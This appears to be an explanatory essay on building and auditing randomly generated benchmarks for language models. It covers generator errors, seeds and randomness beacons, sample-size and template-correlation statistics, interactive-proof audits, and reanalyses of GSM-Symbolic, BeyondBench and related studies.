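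Raising the difficulty setting can also make a puzzle impossible. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested models on a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. The larger puzzles used a three-person boat, but *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that this makes the puzzle unsolvable for more than five pairs, so the models' failures at those sizes were not evidence about their reasoning. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) confirmed the limit and found that a four-person boat was enough at every size tested, up to ten pairs.

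A short search would have caught this. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat must be on one bank or the other, which makes at most 2¹³ = 8,192 situations. A computer can check every legal crossing between them almost instantly and find that no route gets everyone to the far bank.

Ambiguous items often come from a mismatch between the text and the code. The expression 2 ** 3 ** 2, where ** means "to the power of", conventionally equals 2⁹, or 512. One SynLogic generator worked from left to right, which gives 8², or 64, so a model that followed the convention would have been marked wrong.

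If a question has several right answers, a generator can discard it or state a rule for choosing among them, such as alphabetical order. Often the best option is to check the reply itself, for example by carrying out a proposed plan to see whether it reaches the goal. For this reason, *ReSyn* pairs each question with a checker instead of a stored answer.

Direct checking doesn't suit every question, and a generator with a weak solver can store a wrong answer even when the right one is unique. The task in SynLogic's minesweeper generator was to find all the hidden cells that must contain mines, but the generator worked out its own answer using only the simplest rule of inference. A model that reasoned further could find mines missing from the stored answer.

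The numbers a template draws may differ in size from those in the original problem. If the original had boxes of 12 pencils and the template draws box sizes from 10 to 99, only one draw in 30 is 12 or less. A model that scores lower on the new problems than on the original may have memorized the original, or the multiplication may have become harder. The tester can keep the new numbers about as large as the old ones, or report scores for small and large numbers separately.

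Difficulty also varies between seeds, since the same template can produce both 2 × 10 − 1 and 9 × 97 − 48. When Mondorf and colleagues searched for the variants that a given model found hardest, performance fell by up to five times as much as it did on random variants. Deveci and colleagues describe their 15 difficulty levels as "increasing structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty", so an item at level 10 may not be harder for a model than one at level 9.

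### Checking the generator

A second solver is the most useful check if its author hasn't copied the first one's assumptions. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) has 13 task families about decisions such as whether a booking conflicts with a schedule. For each family, someone who had not read the generator wrote a separate solver, and the solvers agreed with all 7,800 stored answers. Such agreement doesn't show that the wording is clear, so at least two people also screened every item. A revision in October 2026 corrected defects in ten of the 13 families.

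Zhuang and colleagues looked for shortcuts by testing programs that were given only part of each item. In a five-option family, a program given only the options scored 21.3%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. But in a family about whether a tool call is valid, a program that checked only the call's format was right 91.7% of the time. Most of the families contain pairs of items that differ in one detail that changes the answer. In one pair, the total price must be less than 500.84 kronor. A shipping fee of 24.03 brings the total to 500.83, while a fee of 24.05 brings it to 500.85. A model gets credit for the pair only if it answers both items correctly, so crude shortcuts earn much less credit.

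Checkers also need testing. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, tested their checks by altering the conditions in their 240 generated items. The checks rejected all 1,380 altered versions. Deveci and colleagues relied on a single program to work out which arguments succeed, so they rescored the results with a second program by other researchers. No overall score changed by more than 0.1 percentage points.

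When no solver exists, a second reader has to check the items. For *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark based on long real conversations, a model that had played no part in building the data graded all 1,533 items. The researchers then read a sample by hand. They confirmed 34 of the 40 reported problems they checked and found none in 50 items that the model had passed. That is encouraging, although finding none in 50 is compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. The audit found only 7 bad reference replies, but nearly a fifth of the written reasons in one part of the data were wrong. A benchmark can therefore have reliable answers and still misdescribe how a model should reach them.

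### Certificates in SILICA

A certificate is information that lets someone confirm an answer without trusting the program that produced it. *SILICA* (Xu and Guan, 2026) uses certificates to label whether the evidence determines an answer, which is easy to get wrong. The model receives facts about an invented language and a question about that language. It should answer if the facts settle the question and abstain if they don't.

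Eight features with two possible values each define a language. One feature determines whether *helu* means "fox" or "owl", for example, and another whether sentences begin with the subject or the verb. This gives 2⁸ = 256 possible languages. Each item gives a logical rule that exactly 128 of them satisfy, then three dictionary entries. In one item, *pudo* means "red", *levu* means "see" and *reze* means "dog". Each entry fixes one feature and halves the number of remaining languages, from 128 to 64, then 32, then 16.

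With those three features fixed, the rule in this item also fixes the meaning of *helu*. The other four features remain free, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 languages. In all of them *helu* means "fox", so a model should answer if it is asked what the word means. A model asked about word order should abstain, because eight of the languages put the subject first and eight put the verb first.

If the facts leave a question open, the certificate lists two remaining languages that answer it differently. Anyone can check that both languages fit the facts and that their answers differ. If the facts settle the question, the checker has to go through all the remaining languages, which is easy when there are only 16.

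Xu and Guan rejected two earlier designs. In the first, a simple rule that ignored the content of the dictionary entries chose correctly between answering and abstaining 93.05% of the time. The second design prevented this, but the number of remaining languages always revealed the right decision. In the final design, 16 languages always remain, and each set of facts comes with two questions, one that the model should answer and one on which it should abstain. A program that ignores the question makes the same decision on both, so it is right exactly half the time.

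They also wrote an independent program that rebuilt the items and their answers from scratch, and a solver that used only the text shown to models. Both reproduced all 12,288 stored answers. The solver's result shows that the text contains everything needed to solve the items, so missing information doesn't explain why models do badly.

The models did badly. Xu and Guan gave each one 192 groups of eight linked items. In the main test, eight models with up to 32 billion parameters had to answer without visible reasoning. None got a whole group right, although four broke the required format too often for their results to count. A model with 235 billion parameters also got no group right when it answered this way, but got 11 right when it could reason in writing.

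Each certificate is valid only relative to the 128 languages that the item's rule allows. In a real language, *helu* might mean something that isn't on the list. The items are also less varied than their number suggests. They come from 192 templates in four families, and Xu and Guan acknowledge that all four express the same principle. The test supports a precise claim about one kind of inference, but it provides little evidence of how a model would handle missing information in a conversation.

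### What resists generation

A generator needs a rule that separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones, and for many useful tasks nobody knows how to write one. Stojanovski and colleagues say that generators work poorly in areas that require extensive knowledge or creativity, especially where answers have no fixed structure. A program can check that an essay mentions three required facts, but not that it is worth reading. A tester can ask a language model to judge the essay, but then the judge's mistakes affect the scores, which doesn't happen when a solver checks a sum.

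Tasks that test expert judgement are hard to generate for a related reason. Deveci and colleagues give as examples a lawyer who revises an opinion when new evidence arrives and a doctor who has to decide with incomplete information. Their generator tests part of this work, since the model has to reconsider conclusions when arguments conflict. But each item includes formal statements of the arguments and the principles for ranking them. A lawyer has to find the arguments and decide how much weight each deserves, and another competent lawyer may disagree.

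In research, the tester usually doesn't know the answer in advance. This is less of a problem in formal mathematics, because a computer can check a proof that nobody has seen before. *MathlibLemma* (2026) uses newly generated conjectures that come without proofs. If a model fails to prove one, the conjecture may be too hard for the model, or it may be impossible to prove as stated. Experts proved 78% of a sample of the conjectures that the models had left unsolved, so most of the failures in the sample were due to the models' limitations. However, establishing this took the kind of expert labour that a generator is supposed to save. A proof checker also doesn't help decide which conjectures are worth proving.

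## Seeds, sample sizes and outside checks

A generator can supply new items for every test, but a score on them means little if the developer could prepare for those particular items or the tester picked them to get a certain result. Both risks depend on who knows the seed and when they learn it.

### Who knows the seed, and when

Testers can publish a generator so that others can check it for mistakes, and keep only the seed secret. The developer can then practise on the task family without knowing which items will come up. Keeping the seed secret doesn't help if there are few possible seeds. A program that takes its seed from the time of day in seconds can produce only 86,400 different tests, and a developer could generate them all and store the answers. A seed of 128 random bits prevents that, but it doesn't enlarge a small task family. The pencil template still has only 7.2 million texts,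 which a computer can list quickly.

If the tester publishes the seed after the test, anyone can regenerate the items and recheck the marking, but the items are then of little use for testing later models. Publication also doesn't show that the tester chose the seed fairly. If a model's true accuracy is 92%, a tester who tries 100 seeds with 1,000 items each can report about 94% by publishing the best score. A hostile tester could report about 90% by publishing the worst.

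The remedy is to fix everything else first, then take the seed from a public source that neither side controls. This could be a lottery draw or a randomness beacon, which is a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) say the parties must fix the generator, the model, the marking rules, the settings of the audit, and the exact rule for turning the public number into seeds beforehand. They consider a lottery a natural choice because anyone who could steer the draw would normally have a more profitable use for that ability.

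A beacon removes the need to trust the tester's choice of seed. But once the beacon publishes its number, the developer can generate the items too, so someone has to make sure that the model doesn't change afterwards.

| Arrangement | When the developer can know the items | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Secret seed, never published | When the model receives them | The tester may pick a convenient seed, and outsiders can't recheck the test |
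| Secret seed, published after the test | When the model receives them | The tester may have tried other seeds first |
| Seed from a beacon | As soon as the beacon publishes its number | The developer may change the model after that |

### A study that waits for a beacon

Zhu and Wang plan to use a public beacon in a study of eight languages, which will measure how the language of a question and the language a model reasons in affect the model's accuracy and running costs. They will first freeze the generator, the templates and the analysis plan, and name a future round of the beacon in the same record. An outside timestamp will show that the record existed before the beacon's number did. They will combine that number with a label fixed in advance to get the seed.

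Freezing the analysis plan prevents another kind of selection. There are so many combinations of language and model that researchers who chose their comparisons after seeing the results could probably find one that was striking only by chance. Zhu and Wang commit to five main tests and to a correction for running all five.

Zhu and Wang's study is still a protocol, so they report no model's performance. They tested their checks on 240 trial items, because the real items can't be generated until the beacon produces its number. The size of the study isn't final either. The initial plan has 240 items, three models, three limits on the length of reasoning and 22 combinations of languages, which makes 47,520 runs. When they simulated the analysis under provisional assumptions, they needed 2,352 items to be reasonably sure of detecting the effects they care about, which would mean about 466,000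 runs.

### Why an ordinary pseudorandom program is good enough

A task generator needs many random choices, so a program stretches the seed into a stream of bits that determine the templates, names and numbers. If the program is a good cryptographic generator, the argument about quicksort applies here too. Suppose a model's average score on items built from the program's bits differed noticeably from its average on items built from coin flips. Then building the items, running the model and marking its answers would be an efficient test for telling the program's bits from coin flips. A good generator passes every efficient test of this kind, so the two averages can't differ noticeably.

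Fair sampling requires much less than this. Couteau and colleagues use draws that are only pairwise independent, meaning that any one draw gives no information about any other single draw. Suppose a family has 1,009 items, numbered from 0 to 1,008. The tester picks two random numbers in that range, say 250 and 400, starts at 250 and repeatedly adds 400, subtracting 1,009 whenever the total exceeds 1,008. The test consists of items 650, 41, 441, 841 and so on.

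This method fails as a pseudorandom number generator, because anyone who sees two draws can work out the rest. But each item is equally likely to come up at each position, and any two draws are independent. The variance of an average depends only on the individual draws and on pairs of them, so the standard error of the score is the same as for fully independent draws. The method needs the number of items to be prime, as 1,009 is.

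The generator's statistical quality is rarely the weak point. Even a perfect generator will give a misleading test if someone can guess the seed, or try several seeds and keep the one they like best. But a tester who reveals items one at a time while the model can still change needs a cryptographic generator, because otherwise the developer could predict later items from earlier ones.

### How many items a score needs

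Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that is safe whatever the model's true accuracy. For *n* independent items marked right or wrong, the probability that the score is more than *t* away from the true average is at most

2 exp(−2*nt*²).

To get a score within 1 point of the true score with 95% confidence, we set *t* = 0.01 and require this bound to be at most 0.05. That gives *n* = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 items. Getting within 2 points takes about 4,600 items, and within 5 points about 740. Halving the error takes four times as many items.

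These numbers are cautious. If the true accuracy is 92%, the usual standard-error formula gives about 2,800 items for a 1-point margin, but a tester doesn't know the accuracy in advance. If the draws are independent only in pairs, the guarantee relies on Chebyshev's inequality, a weaker result that requires 50,000 items. Rare failures are a separate problem. Kaur shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that the number of items needed grows as failures get rarer.

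Testers often want to compare two models. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can calculate how many items they need for an 80% chance of detecting a given gap. By its standard formula, distinguishing a model that scores 92% from one that scores 90% takes about 3,200 items per model if the models answer different items. If both answer the same items and disagree on only 60 in every 1,000, about 1,200 are enough.

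### When items share a template

All these calculations assume that items are independent. Variants of one template are not independent if the tester wants to know about problems beyond the test's templates, because a model that solves one version of the pencil problem will probably solve the next.

Suppose a test has *R* templates with *V* variants each. Let *ρ* (rho) be the correlation between the model's results on two variants of the same template. If *ρ* is 0, variants are as good as unrelated problems. If it is 1, the model gets every variant of a template right or every one wrong, so the second variant adds nothing. The number of independent items that would give an equally precise score is

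*RV* / (1 + (*V* − 1)*ρ*).

Suppose a benchmark has 100 templates with 50 variants each, and the correlation between scores on variants of the same template is 0.5. The effective sample size is then 5,000 divided by 25.5, or about 196 independent items. At a score of 92%, the 95% interval is plus or minus 3.8 percentage points. Treating all 5,000 items as independent would give plus or minus 0.75.

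The variance of the score shows why more variants hardly help. If *σ*² is the variance of a single result, the variance of the average is

*σ*² [ *ρ*/*R* + (1 − *ρ*)/(*RV*) ].

The *ρ*/*R* term comes from the random choice of templates. It doesn't contain *V*, so even infinitely many variants of 100 templates would give only as much precision as 100/0.5 = 200 independent items.

| Templates | Variants of each | Items | Equivalent independent items |
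|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 196 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 |
| 200 | 25 | 5,000 | 385 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 1,667 |

The correlation may be higher than 0.5. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, ran a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic and scored each problem by the model's success over 16 attempts. Scores for problems from the same template had a correlation of 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the overall score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Error bars that ignored the templates were about as wide for ten templates as for 100, so with ten templates the nominal 95% interval contained the right score only 51% of the time. With 20 templates, doubling the variants of each from five to ten would reduce the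 standard deviation by only about 2%.

Templates can also be related to one another. The 250 templates Qiu used came from only 100 original questions, each in two or three versions of different difficulty.

Other groupings matter less. SWE-bench Verified takes its programming tasks from 12 software projects, and for a typical system, differences between projects accounted for only about 3% of the variation in results. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. The correlation between results on tasks from the same project varied across systems, so a tester can't safely apply a figure measured on one model to another.

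A common way to allow for groups is to estimate the error by resampling whole templates instead of single items. *evalci* can do this, and Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) did it when they reanalysed GSM-Symbolic in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. But Qiu found that with only ten templates, intervals built this way contained the right score 85% of the time instead of 95%. When all 40 programming tasks came from a single project, the intervals never contained the right score, because there was only one group to resample. When there are too few groups, results from earlier systems can help estimate the spread. For SWE-bench, data from three earlier systems predicted the spread for a typical new one almost as well as data from ten.

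If the claim covers only the 100 templates in the test, the choice of templates adds no random error, and with a correlation of 0.5 the 5,000 items give the same precision as 10,000 independent draws from the family. The test can therefore measure performance on its own task family very precisely while giving a quite imprecise estimate for word problems in general.

### Letting the owner run most of the test

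A developer that reports its own score has a reason to exaggerate it, but an outsider who repeats the whole test has to do as much work as the developer did. Couteau and colleagues study an alternative called an interactive proof, in which the model's owner does most of the work and an auditor who doesn't trust the owner checks a small part of it.

Suppose an owner claims that a model gets 92% of a generator's items right. The auditor wants to accept the claim if it is within 1 point of the truth and reject it if it is off by more than 5. The tolerated gap, *g*, is the difference between these limits, which is 4 points or 0.04. For errors between 1 and 5 points, the auditor may go either way. The simplest of the paper's methods, with settings that suit this case, works like this:

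1. The two sides fix 18,445 items, enough for the model's score on them to be within 1 point of its true accuracy at 95% confidence.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them and reports each result.
3. The auditor rejects the claim if the reported score is more than 3 points away from 92%.
4. The auditor picks 299 items at random, runs and marks them independently, and rejects the claim if any result differs from the owner's report.

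If the true accuracy is below 87%, the model will almost certainly score below 88% on these items. The owner must report at least 89% to pass the third step, which means misreporting more than 1% of the results. Each recheck then has more than a 1% chance of finding a misreported result, and the chance that all 299 rechecks miss is less than 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. Adding the 5% risk of an unrepresentative sample gives a false claim at most about a 10% chance of surviving.

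If the auditor wants a gap of 2 points instead of 4, the owner must run about 73,800 items and the auditor must recheck about 600. Halving the gap quadruples the owner's work but only doubles the auditor's, because the first grows as 1/*g*² and the second as 1/*g*. Couteau and colleagues prove that no method can improve on either rate in general.

The owner must report the results before learning which items the auditor will recheck. Otherwise it could report those items' results honestly and lie about the rest. A beacon can choose the 18,445 items in public, but the auditor must privately choose which 299 to recheck.

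Some of the paper's methods avoid sending thousands of separate results. In one, the owner reports the total number of right answers, then the totals for the first and second half of the items. The auditor picks one half, asks for it to be split again, and continues until a single item is left, which takes at most 15 splits here. If a total is false, at least one of its halves must be false too, and the owner must report both before knowing which one the auditor will pick.

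### Fresh data or an agreed random string

How much work the auditor saves depends on where the items come from. If the claim concerns real conversations or real students' questions, the auditor has to collect the whole sample, on the order of 1/*g*² items, and can save work only on running and marking them. Couteau and colleagues prove that no exchange with the owner can reduce this number, unless the claimed rate is close to 0 or 100%. An owner making a false claim can always behave exactly as it would if the claim were true, so the auditor can detect the falsehood only from its own data.

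With a generator and an agreed random string, both sides can work out any item, such as number 7,204, whenever they need it. The auditor in the example builds only the 299 items it rechecks. Any number of auditors can check the same results from the owner, each with 299 items of its own. The owner needs about 30,000 items to support claims about ten marking rules at once, because the number of items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

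These savings assume that the owner and auditor mark answers the same way. They will for arithmetic, but may not for essays or judgements of harm. The paper's method for handling disagreement reduces the useful gap by twice the disagreement rate. If the two sides disagree on 1% of answers, a 4-point gap shrinks to 2 points, and at 2% the guarantee disappears. The proofs also assume that the model gives the same reply to the same item each time, so the two sides have to fix any setting that makes its replies vary.

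### A frozen model and the right distribution

In practice, the most important assumption is that the model is frozen before anyone knows the random string. Couteau and colleagues exclude the case where an owner changes the model after seeing the items, and they list it among the most important open problems. Such an owner could train the model on all 18,445 items and report its results honestly, and every recheck would produce the same results.

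If a model's files are public, an auditor can record a digital fingerprint of them in advance and compare it later, as Zhu and Wang intend to do. This is much harder when the model runs on its owner's servers, because a fingerprint doesn't show that the replies come from those files. The guarantee doesn't carry over when the model is updated, so the new version needs a new audit.

The proof also covers only the distribution that the generator produces. Suppose the share of any kind of item differs by at most *τ* (tau) between the generated items and the problems people really ask. A claim that is within 5 points of the truth for the generator is then within 5 points plus *τ* for real use. The audit does not measure *τ*, and Couteau and colleagues warn that estimating it may itself take a large sample. The same *τ* can cause larger errors in claims about small groups of items. If a group makes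 up 10% of the generated items, a *τ* of only 1 point could shift its score by as much as 22 points.

The templates are part of this problem. If the generator has 100 templates, the owner's 18,445 items are enough to establish the model's average score on those 100. But an auditor may want to know how the model does on word problems in general. If the model's results on items from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the 18,445 items give the auditor about as much information as 200 independent items.

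## What randomised tests have found about language models

When researchers replace published questions with newly generated versions, language models usually score lower. The drop is easy to measure but harder to explain, because the new versions may also differ from the originals in other ways, such as having larger numbers or a stricter marking rule.

### One hundred school problems, fifty versions of each

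The best-studied case is the set of templates that includes the cook and the shrimps. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test set into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They divided the 5,000 questions into 50 tests, each with one version of every template, and ran 25 models on them. Twenty-one were open models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and the other four were OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. All are now well out of date.

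For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the 100 original questions was above the middle of the 50 new scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions might have leaked into the training data. The drop from the original score to the new ones varied considerably between models and was negligible for GPT-4o.

The scores also varied from one new test to the next. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the best and worst of the 50 scores were about 15 points apart even though only names and numbers had changed, but chance alone would produce that much variation. The model averaged about 82%. If it had an 82% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, its scores on 100-question tests would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and the best of 50 would typically beat the worst by about 17. A pupil who understood every problem but slipped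 on nearly one in five would vary just as much. The variation shows that the model solved some versions of a problem and failed on others, but not why.

Changing only the names had much less effect than changing the numbers. This is equally consistent with models having memorized answers and with models being weak at arithmetic.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems longer by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An added clause cuts the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which lowers the cost to $24. A second clause takes 25% off bills over $10, which lowers it to $18. Scores fell with each added clause, and they fell faster as the problems got harder. The researchers took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. But a conditional discount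 may be a harder step than another price band, and the researchers acknowledge that a clause doesn't always add exactly one step.

The researchers hypothesized from these results, and from another about irrelevant details, that the models of the time were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitated steps from their training data.

### A second analysis of twenty models

Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open models to find out which drops were larger than chance would explain. For each language model, they fitted an equation with a separate effect for each question:

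log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *u*ₜ + *bv*.

Here *p* is the probability of a right answer, *a* is the model's general level, and *u*ₜ adjusts for how much easier or harder template *t* is than average. *v* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, so *b* measures the effect of using a new version. Researchers usually report *b* as an odds ratio, *e*ᵇ. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a ratio of 0.5 means the odds are half as high on a new version as on the original.

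Only eight of the 20 models had a drop that was statistically significant at the 5% level. Twenty tests at that level produce one false alarm on average, even if no model has a real drop. After a correction for this, only the drop for phi-2, another small Microsoft model, remained significant. Its score fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

The other 19 models did not necessarily do equally well on both sets. All but one of the 20 models did worse on the new versions, and scores fell by 5.3 points on average. Llama 3 8B Instruct's score fell by 7.1 points, but the drop was not statistically significant. The 95% interval for its odds ratio ran from 0.21 to 1.07, which is consistent with a severe drop or none at all. One reason the comparison is imprecise is that each model answered only 100 originals, and adding new versions doesn't make up for that.

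The 19 drops in score are not independent evidence, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be easier than a typical new version, all the models would tend to do better on them.

The originals were easier in at least one respect. Mirzadeh and colleagues had aimed to keep the numbers close to those in GSM8K, but Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions contained larger ones. The share of numbers below a given size differed between the two sets by up to 12 percentage points. To see whether this affected scores, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. The pencil problem's total is 3.7 with the numbers 6, 48 and 17, and 4.6 with 9, 97 and 48. When they included this total in the equation, only four of the eight drops were still significant.

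This result is weaker than the claim that larger numbers explained half of the drops. For Phi-3.5-mini, the adjustment moved the odds ratio from 0.33 to 0.59, so the size of the numbers may account for much of its drop. For Gemma 2B, the ratio moved from 0.42 to 0.49, just enough for the drop to lose statistical significance. All eight ratios stayed below 1.

Długosz and colleagues got clearer evidence about phi-2 by changing the prompt, which had contained eight example problems worked out in English. When they replaced these solutions with short Python functions, so that a computer did the arithmetic, phi-2 got 63.0% of the original test problems and 66.6% of the new versions right. With carefully structured English solutions, it still scored 17 points lower on the new versions than on the originals. Phi-2 could apparently work out which calculation a new version required about as well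 as it could for an original, but often got the calculation wrong.

A drop can also disappear because the model does badly on the original problems. With one set of reworded solutions, Llama 3 8B's score on the originals fell from 55% to 21%, and it often gave no answer. It scored only 4 points lower on the new versions, but a score of 21% has less room to fall than one of 55%.

Two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, fit the 2024 interpretation best. Their drops of 7 to 8 points remained significant after the adjustment for larger numbers, but disappeared when the researchers reworded the worked examples. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was that the models relied on patterns from training. But even these drops are not significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

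The evidence supports only a modest version of the original claim. Open models of 2024 tended to do somewhat worse on new versions of familiar problems, partly because the arithmetic was harder. The results don't show that language models in general can't reason, and different models seem to have failed in different ways. The open models were also small. *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations*, an earlier critique, pointed out that nearly all of them had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

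### When the new questions are harder

In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger gap. They wrote generators for 44 tasks, from adding lists of numbers to solving sudokus, and tested 101 models, the newest from 2025. According to their summary, models with claimed scores over 90% on benchmarks like GSM8K reach only about 50% on "equivalent dynamically generated tasks".

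But the tasks aren't equivalent. The chart with this claim uses the hardest group of tasks, which includes sudoku, the Tower of Hanoi and placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. These have little in common with the problem about sharing out Beth's cookies. Even the easy group uses lists of 8 to 64 numbers between −1,000 and 1,000.

Length alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a model hasn't memorized anything and gets each step of arithmetic right 99% of the time. It will solve 95% of five-step word problems (0.99⁵) but only 53% of sums of 64 numbers, which take 63 additions (0.99⁶³).

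BeyondBench's results also suggest that accuracy depends heavily on difficulty. Models solved 80% to 90% of sudokus on a 4×4 grid but under 10% on a 9×9 grid, although the generator produced the puzzles at both sizes. Yang and colleagues saw accuracy fall similarly on their coloured grids when they kept the rule the same but made it more work to apply. They suggest that such a model may never have grasped the rule. It may equally have grasped the rule and made more mistakes on longer tasks. Larger puzzles aren't always harder for models. In puzzles where letters stand for digits, one open model's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer.

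BeyondBench doesn't compare published puzzles with new ones of the same kind and size, so it can't measure how much novelty matters. It therefore offers little evidence that the high scores on GSM8K came from memorization.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that a model is very unlikely to have seen any particular item, because each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible items. However, in their formal argument they count combinations of settings and random seeds, and two seeds can produce the same item. They put the number of Tower of Hanoi puzzles at more than 10¹⁸, but with three pegs, 3 to 12 discs, any legal starting position, any target peg and any three letters as labels, there are only about 37 billion, unless the generator varies something else. There are still far too many for a model to have memorized by accident, but the same short procedure solves all of them.

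They also used the seed 42 for every model, which was fair because all the models faced the same problems. But they published the seed with the code, so a test of any later model needs a new one.

Training a model on generated items can raise its score even when the test uses a new seed. When Srivastava and colleagues trained five models on 66,000 generated items and tested them with a different seed, scores rose by 27% to 38% on the easy and medium tasks and by 10% to 15% on the hard ones. They present the small gain on the hard tasks as a sign that the benchmark resists contamination. The gains on the other tasks show how far a developer could raise a score even if no test items leaked.

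### What tools change

Scores on algorithmic tasks depend heavily on whether the model may run code, since a task like adding 64 numbers is tedious in writing but trivial in Python. Srivastava and colleagues tested several models with and without tools (a calculator, code execution and web search).

| Model | Tools | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 88.4% | 61.6% | 50.3% | 66.8% |
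| GPT-5 | All | 97.3% | 81.7% | 71.7% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | None | 58.3% | 33.6% | 22.3% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | All | 96.1% | 80.1% | 69.8% | 82.0% |

GPT-5 led its much smaller relative by 29 points without tools, but by less than 2 points with them. Web search added almost nothing, as we would expect if the answers aren't online.

Tools can even reverse a ranking. On the BeyondBench leaderboard, GPT-5 leads GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by 71.7% to 59.4% on the hard tasks. GPT-5 had tools in that comparison, and the leaderboard's note about tools mentions only the GPT-5 family. Without tools, GPT-5 scored 50.3%, below the open model's score. Srivastava and colleagues, however, treat GPT-5's lead as a gap between proprietary and open models.

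It is reasonable to expect tools to matter this much, because many generators get their answer key by running a solver, and a model that can run code can often run a similar one. The item then tests whether the model can recognize the problem and describe it correctly to a program, rather than whether it can carry out a long procedure without mistakes. A generator can avoid this by using problems that are hard even for a computer, such as factoring huge numbers. Otherwise, a score on generated puzzles means little unless the tester says which tools the model had.

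### New constants in physics problems

In *ABench-Physics*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) changed the constants in 100 physics problems and tested 15 models. Accuracy fell by 22.5 percentage points on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode fell from 75% to 53%. The physical situation stayed the same in each problem, so the researchers concluded that models often rely on superficial pattern matching.

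However, the two percentages are scored differently. The model solved 75% of the problems in a single version, while the 53% counts only problems for which it got every new version right. The released set has three new versions of each problem.

Suppose a model can always solve half of the problems and has an even chance on every attempt at the rest. It will score about 75% on any one version. It will get all three versions right for the half it can always solve and for one in eight of the others, or about 56% of the problems. That is a drop of 19 points, even though no version is harder or less familiar than another. The 15 real drops were between 19 and 28 points, so the rule that all three versions must be right could account for most of the average drop.

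The strict rule makes sense for measuring how many problems a model can solve reliably. To find out whether new constants make a difference, the researchers could have reported average accuracy across the new versions, or asked each original question three times and required three right answers.

### Experiments on invented organisms

*LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) uses random generation to study how a model reaches a result. Each seed produces an imaginary organism whose genes strengthen or weaken one another. In the main tests, an organism has 20 genes and the model can run 31 experiments, such as blocking a gene and seeing which traits change. The model then has to predict the effect of altering two genes at once. All the names are invented, so the model can't get the answers from facts about real biology.

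The researchers tested seven language models on 20 organisms in each of six conditions. At medium difficulty, four of the models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 0.86 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The other three, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, scored between 0.67 and 0.78. These scores are less impressive given that a program that ran no experiments and predicted 0.5 for every trait scored 0.65 in a related run on healthy organisms of the same size and difficulty. The program scored this well because altering two genes leaves most traits close to their normal level of 0.5.

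In half of the conditions, the organism had a hidden fault, and the model had to name the fault before it could try a repair. On organisms of medium difficulty, four models scored at least 0.90 for repair, but none of the four scored above 0.55 for diagnosis. A repair can work without the right diagnosis because changing one gene can compensate for a fault in another. If the researchers had scored only the repairs, they would have given these models credit for understanding that they didn't have. (Some organisms have alternative faults with identical symptoms, so a wrong diagnosis isn't always poor reasoning.)

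In 56 sessions, the fault was in one of the external signals that act on the genes. A signal that is stuck on can look just like a gene that is stuck on. The model can tell them apart by activating the signal, since this has no effect if the signal is already on. Models ran that experiment in 36 of the sessions, but only one of the 56 earned any credit for diagnosis, and that was half credit for naming the right signal with the wrong type of fault.

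Gogleva and colleagues warned in a note added in November 2026 that later fixes to the software affect some of the results and comparisons, so the precise figures may change.

### Irrelevant details and the models of 2026

The largest drops in score in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding irrelevant details to the questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but the models o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. All the models did worse when Mirzadeh and colleagues added such details, and Phi-3-mini's score dropped by more than 65%. Długosz and colleagues didn't retest this part of the study.

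*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the 2024 GSM-Symbolic tests with newer models. The original problems with irrelevant details weren't available, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 add a distracting clause to questions from the templates, which gave them 945 usable items. They found nearly the same drop as in 2024, when irrelevant details lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.0%.

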